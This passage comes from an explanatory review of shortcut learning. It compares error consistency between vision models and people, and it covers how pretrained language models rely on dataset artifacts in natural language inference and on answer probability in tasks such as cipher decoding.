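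Researchers could isolate differences in features by choosing distortion strengths at which the model and people are about equally accurate, and by showing people the same images twice. A person who gets an image right once and wrong the next time is probably not failing because of the image's features. Published comparisons rarely take both steps, so low error consistency is usually weaker evidence than it appears that models and people use different features.

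### Comparing the wrong answers

Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person and a model both misclassify a photograph of a bear, they count as agreeing even if the person answers "cat" and the model answers "book". *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) compares this to marking an exam without looking at which wrong options the students chose. Two students who repeatedly choose the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding.

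Their alternative, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers got wrong. It applies the same formula to the labels they chose:

misclassification agreement = (observed label agreement − expected label agreement) / (1 − expected label agreement)

Among the images both observers misclassified, observed label agreement is the share to which they gave the same wrong label. Expected label agreement is the product of the two observers' rates of using a label, summed over all labels. In the example with 200 images, there were 20 such images. If the observers gave the same wrong label to 8 of them, observed agreement would be 0.40. If they also spread their answers evenly over 16 categories, expected agreement would be about 0.06, and misclassification agreement would be 0.36.

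Kappa and misclassification agreement can diverge in either direction. Xu and colleagues calculated both for pairs of people and models on 14 image sets from the 2021 comparison. Some pairs had high kappa but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images that both observers often got wrong. Others had the reverse, mostly where accuracy was high.

On very low-contrast images, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* finds that people, too, agree strongly about which images are hard but little about which wrong label to choose, plausibly because low contrast hides the object without suggesting another one. People have similar kappas with each other under mild noise and mild blur, but they choose the same wrong label much more often under noise.

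Misclassification agreement therefore adds information but cannot replace kappa. It excludes every image that only one observer got wrong, and those images are the clearest evidence that the observers find different images hard. It also uses less data, only 20 of the 200 images in the example, and would use even fewer with a highly accurate model.

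## Which vision models make humanlike errors

None of the 52 models that Geirhos and colleagues compared in 2021 makes errors much like people's. Their error consistency with people, averaged over the 17 sets of altered images, ranges from 0.14 to 0.28, whereas error consistency between people is 0.43.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
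| BiT-M ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.28 million | 50.1% | 0.24 |
| ViT-L | 1.28 million | 70.6% | 0.22 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.21 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 59.6% | 0.18 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |

Accuracy poorly predicts a model's error consistency with humans. Noisy Student is the most accurate of the 52 models, but only seven have lower error consistency. Training on more images does not reliably raise error consistency either. The ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images scores no higher than the one trained on 1.28 million.

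Small differences in the table may mean nothing. A second ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet without adversarial training, scores 0.18 instead of 0.21, so details of the training recipe can shift the score by 0.03. It is the baseline for the adversarially trained networks, which share its architecture and training images. Error consistency rose from 0.18 for this baseline to 0.24 as the attacks used in training got stronger, even though accuracy fell. Changing the training objective can therefore raise error consistency without new images.

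In a regression over all 52 models, transformers and models trained on datasets larger than ImageNet had higher error consistency. The regression showed no overall effect of self-supervision, but the effect of dataset size depended on the training objective. CLIP seems to be the only model trained on a large dataset with an objective other than predicting labels, so that last result probably depends on CLIP alone.

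### Networks agree with one another

Networks mostly fail on the same images as other networks. On sketches, Geirhos and colleagues found one large cluster of models with similar errors, including ordinary convolutional networks, self-supervised networks, adversarially trained networks and vision transformers. People formed a separate cluster. CLIP and SWSL were less clearly separated from people, and a few models trained on large datasets made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks, which no earlier model had done.

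Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks share errors because they share shortcuts. Any sufficiently flexible network will find the cues that predict the labels in its training images, so networks trained on the same images should end up with similar rules. This led to two predictions:

- Two networks with the same architecture but very different training images should agree less than two different architectures trained on the same images.
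- A standard network should agree more with a flexible network, such as a vision transformer, than with one whose design prevents it from using most cues. The constrained network in their test was BagNet-9, which sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

The table gives each network's error consistency with a standard ResNet-50.

| Network | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
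|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five sets, though the difference was small for the first prediction on silhouettes and for the second on cue-conflict images. Some of the larger differences are probably due to differences in accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures is much better at recognising repainted photographs than a standard one, which limits how high the kappa between the two can be.

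The results could also have an explanation that doesn't involve shortcuts. Networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same features and share the same gaps in their training data, whether or not those features fail elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues present the hypothesis as a starting point and acknowledge that it could be wrong.

Networks also have an advantage over people in such comparisons because they make no random slips. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have a kappa of 0.71 on silhouettes, while Athreya and Malladi found an average of 0.49 between people. Human slips could account for part of that difference.

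### Where accuracy brings agreement with people

The averages over 17 image sets combine two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicts its error consistency with people. Models trained on large datasets do better on both measures, with CLIP first and SWSL close behind. On the other twelve sets, more accurate models do not make more humanlike errors, and a large gap between models and people remains.

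The five sets are the ones where people are still more accurate than the models, so the cap on kappa explains part of this pattern. On edge drawings, for example, ResNet-50's low accuracy keeps its kappa with people near zero, and a more accurate model can score higher. Once a model is more accurate than people, further gains in accuracy lower the cap again.

The rise on the five sets is therefore weaker evidence for humanlike features than it seems, and the lack of a rise on the other twelve is weaker evidence against them. The many sketches on the web may also partly explain CLIP's nearly human agreement on sketches.

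### Why CLIP scores higher

Geirhos and colleagues tested three explanations for CLIP's high error consistency. The first was the amount of data. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images, close to CLIP's 400 million, but has one of the lowest error consistency scores, so a large number of images is not enough. Geirhos and colleagues note that the two models' labels also differ in quality, because Noisy Student learned from labels generated by a network, while CLIP learned from text on the web.

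The second explanation was that CLIP was trained on better labels, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. But training a ResNet-50 on CLIP's labels for ImageNet did little to improve error consistency or accuracy, whether the labels gave only CLIP's top category for each image or its full set of probabilities. ImageNet's labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The richer content of captions could still explain it, because CLIP's labels for ImageNet were limited to the same 1,000 categories.

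The third explanation was CLIP's objective of matching images with text. The CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 has the same objective but did poorly on most distorted images, so the objective is not enough either. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the objective and the architecture interact. Training CLIP's vision transformer on the same 400 million images with a different objective would have shown whether the image-text objective is necessary, but they did not do this.

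Accuracy alone does not explain CLIP's error consistency with people. CLIP normally averages over 80 differently worded prompts for each category. When Jaini and colleagues gave it only one, its accuracy fell to 55%, about the same as ResNet-50's 56%. Its error consistency was still 0.26, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50.

### Generative classifiers

In 2023, Jaini and colleagues reported higher error consistency for Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, which was not trained to classify images. Its error consistency was 0.31 and its shape bias was 99%.

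Imagen classifies an image by how closely it can restore noisy copies under a prompt for each category. One noisy copy would give an unreliable answer, so the researchers used many, with random amounts of noise, and chose the category *y* with the lowest average of

w(t) · ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the test image, x_t is the image with noise level t, and x̃ is the restoration under the prompt for *y*. The weight w(t) = exp(−7t) makes restorations from less noisy copies count more. The average approximates how improbable the image is under the model, given the category. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable category given the image is the one that makes the image most probable.

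The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, which does the same with a compressed version of the image, and Parti, which converts an image into a sequence of tokens and predicts them one by one. Parti can therefore compute the probability of an image directly, without adding noise.

| Model | Input size in pixels | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 × 64 | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
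| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 × 256 | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 224 × 224 | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 × 224 | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |

On cue-conflict images, the generative models' errors clustered with people's, while other models' errors clustered with one another. This largely repeats the shape bias result, because the benchmark scores the shape category as correct for these images.

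Jaini and colleagues concluded that generative classifiers are among the best available models of how people recognise objects. They also saw the results as a reason to train vision models generatively. The results would also matter for neuroscience, where researchers have long debated whether the brain recognises objects by modelling how the world produces images.

To find out where the shape bias comes from, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise added to the images. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. They concluded that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor. But the network was still trained to predict labels, so the experiment shows an effect of noise, not of generative training. The noise did little to make the network's errors more humanlike. Error consistency rose to 0.24 with noise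 only in training, and fell to 0.18 with noise in both training and testing.

Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their three generative models differ in size, training data, input resolution and text encoder, so they cannot attribute the results to any one factor.

### Blurring the input

Wolff and colleagues suspected that Imagen's results were due to its input resolution. Imagen first generates a 64 by 64 pixel image, which two further networks enlarge. Jaini and colleagues used only the first network and shrank the benchmark's 224 by 224 pixel images to fit it, leaving about one pixel for every twelve in the original. Shrinking an image this much removes fine detail, much as blurring does.

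To test this, Wolff and colleagues removed fine detail from the input of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an open-source version of CLIP with no generative training. They did not retrain the model, which was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. The human data still came from people who had seen the original images.

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
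| OpenCLIP, original images | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| OpenCLIP, images passed through a learned filter | 95% | 73% | 0.38 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

Shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's, and blurring them raised it further. More blur always increased shape bias, while error consistency peaked at a moderate blur and then declined. Blurring or shrinking the images raised both measures for almost every model that Wolff and colleagues tested. With blurred images, an ordinary ResNet-101 had a shape bias of 80%, slightly higher than Jaini and colleagues had achieved by training a ResNet-50 with noise.

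To test whether another alteration would work better than blur, Wolff and colleagues optimised a filter to make OpenCLIP's errors as humanlike as possible. The filter could strengthen or weaken every level of detail in the images, in any direction. Like blur, the learned filter mainly keeps coarse patterns. They fitted and tested it on the same full set of benchmark images, so its score of 0.38 may be slightly too high. Simple blur has only one adjustable number, so it is much less prone to overfitting.

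Blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average, which raises the maximum possible kappa, but the change in accuracy does not seem to explain the gain. Under Klein and colleagues' copying model, OpenCLIP's original score corresponds to copying about 26% of people's successes and failures. At human accuracy, the same amount of copying would give a kappa of 0.26, well below the 0.37 that the blurred model reached. This calculation is rough because the benchmark scores average over many conditions.

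### Why blur makes errors more humanlike

Wolff and colleagues argue that blur gives the network roughly the information people had. The eye's optics and early visual processing weaken some patterns more than others. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives the inverse of the faintest contrast a person can detect for stripes of a given fineness. With unlimited viewing time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium fineness. When an image appears only briefly, peak sensitivity shifts towards coarser stripes, and fine ones become hard to see.

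Wolff and colleagues used measurements from 1979 to calculate a contrast sensitivity curve for the benchmark's 200-millisecond viewing time and on-screen image size. The blur that best matched this curve was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width as the blur that had given OpenCLIP its most humanlike errors. When they used the curve itself as a filter, error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur.

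This match is good evidence because the measurements of human sensitivity were independent of OpenCLIP, but it is not conclusive. Contrast sensitivity describes the faintest patterns people can see, while most patterns in a photograph are much stronger. The calculation also gives coarse patterns more weight, since they carry most of the contrast in natural images.

A test with longer viewing times would help, because people would see more fine detail and the best blur should then be weaker. Wolff and colleagues did not run one, partly because people would make fewer errors. LAION-C may avoid this problem, since the people Li and colleagues tested made many errors despite much longer viewing times.

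### Whether blur explains Stable Diffusion and Parti

Resizing does not explain the high shape biases of the other two generative models, Stable Diffusion (93%) and Parti (92%). Their input images were enlarged to 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels respectively, so resizing removed no detail. Wolff and colleagues tested the resizing explanation only for Imagen.

Jaini and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion and Parti did fairly well on high-pass images, which contain only fine detail, while Imagen did much worse than people. Although Stable Diffusion and Parti compress images before processing them, which could remove fine detail, they can evidently use detail that Imagen never receives.

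Part of the generative models' apparent advantage in shape bias comes from the prompts. Jaini and colleagues gave these models one prompt per category. CLIP's shape bias is 80% with one prompt per category but 57% with the usual 80 prompts, so it is fairer to compare the generative models' 92–93% with CLIP's 80%. Training data, noise or generative training could explain the remaining difference.

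However, Stable Diffusion and Parti do not make unusually humanlike errors. With the same prompt, Stable Diffusion and CLIP both have an error consistency of 0.26, and Parti's is 0.23. Of the three generative models, only Imagen stood out on this measure, and it was also the only one with low-resolution input. Generative training may contribute to shape bias, but these results give little reason to think it makes errors more humanlike.

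*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* provides a more controlled test. It uses a network that can both classify images and estimate how probable they are, trained with the objective

α · (generative term) + (1 − α) · (classification term)

The researchers trained 11 versions with the same architecture and data, varying α from 0 (classification only) to 1 (generative training only). They also rescaled the generative term during training so that neither term would dominate just because its values were larger. Both shape bias and error consistency with people were highest at intermediate values of α. The poor result at α = 1 is unsurprising because that objective never uses the labels, but the comparison with α = 0 suggests that adding some generative training to a classifier makes its errors more humanlike. The networks are much smaller than Imagen or CLIP, so the effect may differ at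 larger scales.

Generative classifiers have shortcuts of their own. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar et al., 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which uses the same text encoder. Stable Diffusion was better at matching attributes to objects. In pictures of two fruits in their natural colours, it gave the queried fruit the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP.

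But Stable Diffusion lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the researchers changed the background, a weakness that its shape bias of 93% did not reveal. It was also more likely to overlook a wrong description of a small object if a larger object matched the prompt, probably because its score adds up restoration errors over the whole image, so large areas count most. Accounting for the whole image makes the background, such as the grass around a cow, part of the evidence, even though it was supposed to keep generative classifiers from relying on a single cue.

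### The trade-off between accuracy and error consistency

A model with perfect accuracy would have an error consistency of zero with people, so no model can have the best possible score on both measures. Wolff and colleagues calculated which combinations of scores are possible on the benchmark. For each type and strength of distortion, and for every possible number of correct answers, they worked out which images a model should get right to maximize its average kappa with the human participants. These are roughly the images that most people got right. Combining the results across distortions gave a curve of the best possible scores.

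Error consistency on this curve peaks at 0.674, where accuracy is 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The peak can be higher than the error consistency of 0.43 between people because an ideal model reproduces only what people have in common.

Probably no real model can reach the peak. Wolff and colleagues chose the ideal answers knowing how the participants had responded, and each experiment had only four to ten participants. The ideal answers therefore also fit some of the participants' random mistakes, which a model could not predict even if it saw exactly as people do. The realistic maximum is lower than 0.674, but nobody has established by how much.

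The trade-off also appears in real models. OpenCLIP models tend to have their highest error consistency when they are about as accurate as people. The same holds for the three versions of ViT-22B that Jaini and colleagues tested, whose error consistency falls from 0.28 to 0.26 to 0.20 as their accuracy rises from 64% to 80% to 84%.

Wolff and colleagues think the trade-off is fundamental, because a model that beats people must use features that people do not. But if some human errors are slips, a model could beat people just by slipping less. In the earlier example of two people who slip at random, a network with the same vision and no slips would be 80% accurate, yet its kappa with each of them would be 0.78. ViT-22B is also 80% accurate, but its kappa with people is only 0.26, so its higher accuracy alone is unlikely to explain such a low kappa.

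### Agreement at different levels of difficulty

A benchmark average can also hide changes in which models are most humanlike as distortion becomes more severe. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* therefore compares models separately under mild and severe distortion, with severity judged by human accuracy. For each model, it averages kappa and misclassification agreement with people, then divides by the same average computed between people. A ratio of 1 would mean a model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another.

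Models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, ranked high for humanlike errors under both mild and severe distortion. Convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers under mild distortion, but less humanlike errors under severe distortion. The convolutional networks' error consistency with humans fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise.

These rankings may not reflect differences in features. The study matches conditions by how hard they are for people, but it does not match the models' accuracy to people's, and a gap in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. Vision transformers are often more accurate than the other models when distortion is mild, and convolutional networks fail on most images when blur or noise is severe. The rankings may therefore reverse partly because different models are closest to human accuracy at different levels of distortion.

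No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. The researchers conclude that people share more visual features with one another than with any model. However, the comparison does not account for the blur in human vision at short viewing times. The models received fine detail that people may have missed, so some of the difference could have the same cause as OpenCLIP's low score on unblurred images.

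### Models that match people on silhouettes

Athreya and Malladi found four models whose errors on silhouettes agree with people's errors as much as people's errors agree with each other. They tested 45 models on four tasks based on Gestalt principles, which describe how people group parts into wholes. In the silhouette task, models recognised objects from their filled outlines. In the other three, they picked the odd one out among coloured marks, did the same with photographs of objects, and counted the colours in a field of dots.

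On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Thirty of these had error consistency below the human average of 0.49, with a median of 78% of that average. The other four, all proprietary general-purpose models led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded it. Among models that only encode images, CLIP came close to the human level, while BEiT and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, had the least humanlike errors.

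This result shows that a model can be more accurate than people and still make similar errors. But the test has only 80 images, so the scores are imprecise, and a few of the 45 models could reach the human level by luck. Silhouettes also contain no texture, colour or background, so a model that normally relies on those cues has to use the outline, as people do. Agreement on silhouettes is therefore weak evidence of which features the model uses in ordinary photographs.

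Models that behaved like people on one task did not reliably do so on the others. Correlations between models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. People can distinguish groups of dots by colour only up to around 6 to 12 colours, but no family of models showed a similar limit in the counting task.

### How much of the gap reflects different features

Average error consistency with people on the benchmark is 0.21 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for other people. OpenCLIP scores 0.28, which closes about a third of that gap. Blurring OpenCLIP's input raises its score to 0.37 and closes roughly another two fifths, leaving about a quarter.

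| Step | Error consistency with people | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to OpenCLIP | 0.21 to 0.28 | 32% |
| OpenCLIP to OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.28 to 0.37 | 41% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images to people | 0.37 to 0.43 | 27% |

The first step supports the artifact view, since OpenCLIP had far broader training than ResNet-50. But the two models also differ in architecture and size, and the CLIP experiments could not isolate one cause.

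The second step does reflect a difference in features, because OpenCLIP's answers change when it loses fine detail. But if Wolff and colleagues are right about contrast sensitivity, people made little use of that detail because they could barely see it. In that case, this part of the gap comes largely from the 200-millisecond viewing time and would shrink if people had longer to look.

The remaining difference of 0.06 is the best evidence that models and people use the same visible information differently. Human slips cannot explain it, because a network with human vision and no slips would score above 0.43. The true difference is therefore probably larger than 0.06, but how much larger depends on the realistic maximum score, which is unknown.

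Features that people do not use are not necessarily shortcuts. Fine detail misleads OpenCLIP on cue-conflict images, but it usually helped the model recognise distorted objects. Removing it lowered average accuracy on the benchmark from 78% to 72%. Low error consistency thus supports the persistence view's claim that broadly trained networks keep using nonhuman features, but does not show that those features make the networks fail.

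## Shortcuts in language models after broad pretraining

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text by training it to predict missing words or the next word. Until about 2020, they usually went on to fine-tune it on a labelled dataset for each task. Large models now do many tasks from written instructions alone. If the artifact view is right, broad pretraining should help models resist the shortcuts in narrow labelled datasets.

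Much of the research on textual shortcuts uses a task called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

### Two shortcuts in inference datasets

SNLI and MultiNLI are two widely used inference datasets. To build them, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers' habits often revealed the label. Many wrote contradictions by adding a negation, such as "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. For entailments, they tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses,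 they often added a reason or purpose.

Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. They trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, so it could not do the task as intended. It still chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and 54% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. They also tested three of the best inference models of the time, which saw both sentences. On MultiNLI, the most accurate model correctly labeled 88% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, but only 64% of the rest. The first group may also contain easier inferences, but such a large gap suggests that the model relied heavily on the artifacts.

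A second shortcut uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a hypothesis as implied whenever all its words appear in the premise. This word-overlap rule gives the right answer for the first pair below and the wrong answer for the second.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
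| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |

The overlap rule works well on MultiNLI, whose training set has 2,158 pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could learn to label such pairs as contradictions and keep the rule for everything else.

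McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Half of the pairs are entailments. One of the models they tested was BERT, which Google had pretrained on Wikipedia and books. After McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on that dataset. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the answer was entailment and usually wrong when it was not. It scored 0% on passive sentences like the second pair above.

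Human errors followed a different pattern. Three linguists got 97% of a sample right. Crowd workers got only 76%, but they did about equally well on entailments and non-entailments, so they were probably not using the overlap rule.

BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in other tests, so a lack of grammatical information does not explain its failure. Texture-biased image networks similarly contain much of the shape information but make little use of it in their answers. McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failure to MultiNLI having too few examples in which the distinction matters. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, but not always on sentence types that they left out of the added pairs.

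### How much text it takes to favour grammar

BERT's result shows that broad pretraining does not always prevent a shortcut, but it does not show whether more pretraining would help. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter*, with an experiment much like the one on shape bias. Their test sentences set a surface cue against a grammatical one, as cue-conflict images set texture against shape. They also controlled the fine-tuning data so that both cues predicted the label perfectly.

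In one task, a sentence gets the label 1 if its main verb ends in "-ing" and 0 otherwise. In the training data, every sentence labelled 1 also contains the word "the", and no other sentence does, so a model can learn either the grammatical rule or the surface rule about "the". The two rules give different labels on the test sentences. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has "were impressing" as its main verb but does not contain "the", so its label is 1 under the grammatical rule and 0 under the surface rule.

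Warstadt and colleagues made 20 such tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length or capitalised words. They scored each model by the correlation between its answers and those that follow from the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, −1 that it always follows the surface feature, and 0 that it favours neither. Every answer counts towards this score because there are only two labels, whereas the shape bias score leaves some answers out.

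A model might follow the surface cue only because it cannot detect the grammatical one. To rule this out, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on unambiguous data for each feature and excluded results where the model failed to learn the feature. Most models passed most of these checks, although they needed at least 100 million words of pretraining to learn two of the grammatical features.

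The researchers pretrained three versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. When every training sentence fit both the grammatical rule and the surface cue, only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent tendency to follow the grammatical rule, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. The others mostly followed the surface cue. The researchers then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of every 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples that fit only the grammatical rule, to see how many each model needed before it mainly followed that rule.

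| Pretraining text | Counterexamples needed per 10,000 training sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | More than 100 |
| 10 million words | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million words | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion words | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | Few or none |

More pretraining therefore made models easier to steer away from the surface cue. The models pretrained on 10 million to 1 billion words had the same architecture and mix of sources, so the improvement across that range is good evidence that the amount of text matters. RoBERTa-base, however, was also trained on news and web pages, so its greater tendency to follow grammar could come from more varied text as well as more text.

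The type of surface cue also matters. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied strongly on capitalisation. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually ignored the word "the" even when that word perfectly predicted the label.

The sentences in these tasks are artificial, but research on another grammatical task suggests the same conclusion. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes experiments in which Mueller and Linzen pretrained models on text such as Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them to turn statements into questions. Pretraining on large amounts of natural text led the models to generalise by grammatical structure.

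### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) returned to the word-overlap rule in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
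| BERT-base, random start | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Larger models and more pretraining text both weakened the shortcut. This could mean that pretrained models reject the overlap rule by themselves, or that they learn more from the few MultiNLI pairs that contradict it. Tu and colleagues counted 727 such pairs among 393,000. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably by different criteria.)

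To find out which explanation was right, they removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap and fine-tuned the models again. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored near 50% on HANS, no better than a model without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower the scores. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, the models had probably also learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

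Pretraining helped much less with a similar shortcut in another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The PAWS test includes pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which use the same words but differ in meaning. Pretrained models scored 36–43%, while BERT without pretraining scored 41%.

One reason may be that the training data for this task contained only 247 comparable counterexamples. PAWS pairs are also harder to learn from. When the researchers fine-tuned models on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%, but it quickly reached 100% with the same number of HANS pairs.

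Developers can also miss the benefit of counterexamples by stopping fine-tuning too early. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who tracked only MultiNLI accuracy would not see that further training helped.

Both studies suggest that pretraining helps mainly by reducing the number of counterexamples a model needs. By analogy, a broadly pretrained image model might need only a few photographs of cows on beaches to stop relying on grass, but it would probably still need some. RoBERTa-base sometimes chose the grammatical rule without any counterexamples, but those tasks depended on a single grammatical feature. Inference also requires knowing what words mean and how the world works.

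### A shortcut from pretraining itself

In these experiments, the shortcuts came from narrow fine-tuning data. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that broad pretraining can also produce a shortcut. Training a model to predict the next word in internet text teaches it to favour probable text. They predicted that this would cause errors when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

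They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with tasks such as decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12.

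Errors on rare ciphers may only reflect a lack of practice. The effect of answer probability is closer to a shortcut, because favouring probable words works on ordinary text but fails when the correct answer is improbable. This effect supports the persistence view, since training on more text of the same kind would continue to reward it. However, people also guess words from context when they decode a message, so the strategy may be humanlike.

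A different training objective might weaken the effect. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early version, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), and found that the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, the model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

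But the gap returned on harder versions of some tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. Accuracy also still depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and the model generated more text before reaching improbable answers. Since o1-preview dates from September 2024, the effect may be much smaller in current models.

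### Inference without the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether current models can use the artifacts in MultiNLI. They deleted every noun from the test sentences, which often leaves too little information for a person to answer. They then calculated how much of its performance above chance each model kept:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with nouns − chance)

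The accuracy of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI fell from 88% to about 73%. Chance is 33%, so the model kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. Seven large language models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36–70%. On ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that strong models misclassified, the same seven kept only 14–29%. This suggests that they solve many MultiNLI items using artifacts that ANLI mostly lacks. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and a similar 38% on ANLI.

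The models might instead have memorised MultiNLI during pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, some in MultiNLI's style and others without its best-known artifacts. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%).

The researchers also deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not". The advantage then reversed in all seven models tested, which did not include Grok. These models kept 42–59% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the others. They therefore seem to use the same cues that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018.

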